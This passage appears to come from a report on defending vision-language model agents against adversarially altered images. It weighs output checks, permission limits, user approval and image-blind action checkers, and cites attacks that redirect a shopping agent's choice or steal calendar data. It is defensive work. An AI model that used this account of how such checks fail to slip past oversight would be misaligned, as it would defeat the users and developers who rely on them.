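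An output check can reject only answers that aren't permitted. In the traffic-light example, software that accepts only "stop" and "go" will reject "eject", but it will still accept "go" at a red light. To catch that error, the system needs information that doesn't come from the altered picture, such as a signal sent by the traffic light itself. The developer then has to decide what the system does when that information conflicts with the model's output.

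Limited permissions work in a similar way for agents. An agent that can read a calendar but not send email can't email the calendar to an attacker, even if the attacker fully controls its output. This protection doesn't depend on an experimentally measured success rate, provided the software enforces the limit and the model can't change it. However, the agent also can't do any legitimate task that needs the missing permission, and the limit doesn't stop attacks that use permitted actions. A shopping agent must be able to choose products, and the images Han and colleagues tested only changed which product it chose.

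Developers can keep the riskier permissions and require the user's approval each time they are used. The software should show the actual recipient, command or price, because a summary written by the fooled model may be false. Approval would have interrupted the theft of calendar data that Trail of Bits demonstrated. But approving actions takes time, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading them. Approval is also weaker against subtle changes, since someone who asked for a cheap kettle may approve the attacker's kettle because nothing about it looks wrong.

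A separate program can check an action without receiving the image. For example, it might receive only the user's request and the proposed command, and reject a command to copy a private key when the user had asked for help installing software. The altered pixels cannot affect this check directly, but an attacker might still influence it through text the vision model writes. It is therefore safer to pass on the model's command without its explanation.

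Wu, Shah and colleagues' experiments on web agents come closest to measuring how well it works to check an agent's actions without using the image. Their reviewing component reduced the attack's success rate only when it had an accurate caption, and then only slightly, which supports keeping the check independent of the altered picture. However, a check without the image can't judge anything that depends on the image, such as a product's colour. It also adds a model run to each action and will sometimes block actions the user wanted.

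Tests with malicious written instructions don't show how well a defence works against perturbed images. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a web page, but that training doesn't control how the image encoder represents altered pixels. Permission limits and approval requirements should help equally against both attacks, because they restrict the model's action however the attacker caused it.

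These safeguards apply only when the model's output leads to an action that software can block. If a VLM describes a falling share price in optimistic terms and the user then buys the shares, the software has no unauthorised command to block. The user has to check that kind of answer against another source, such as the company's published figures.
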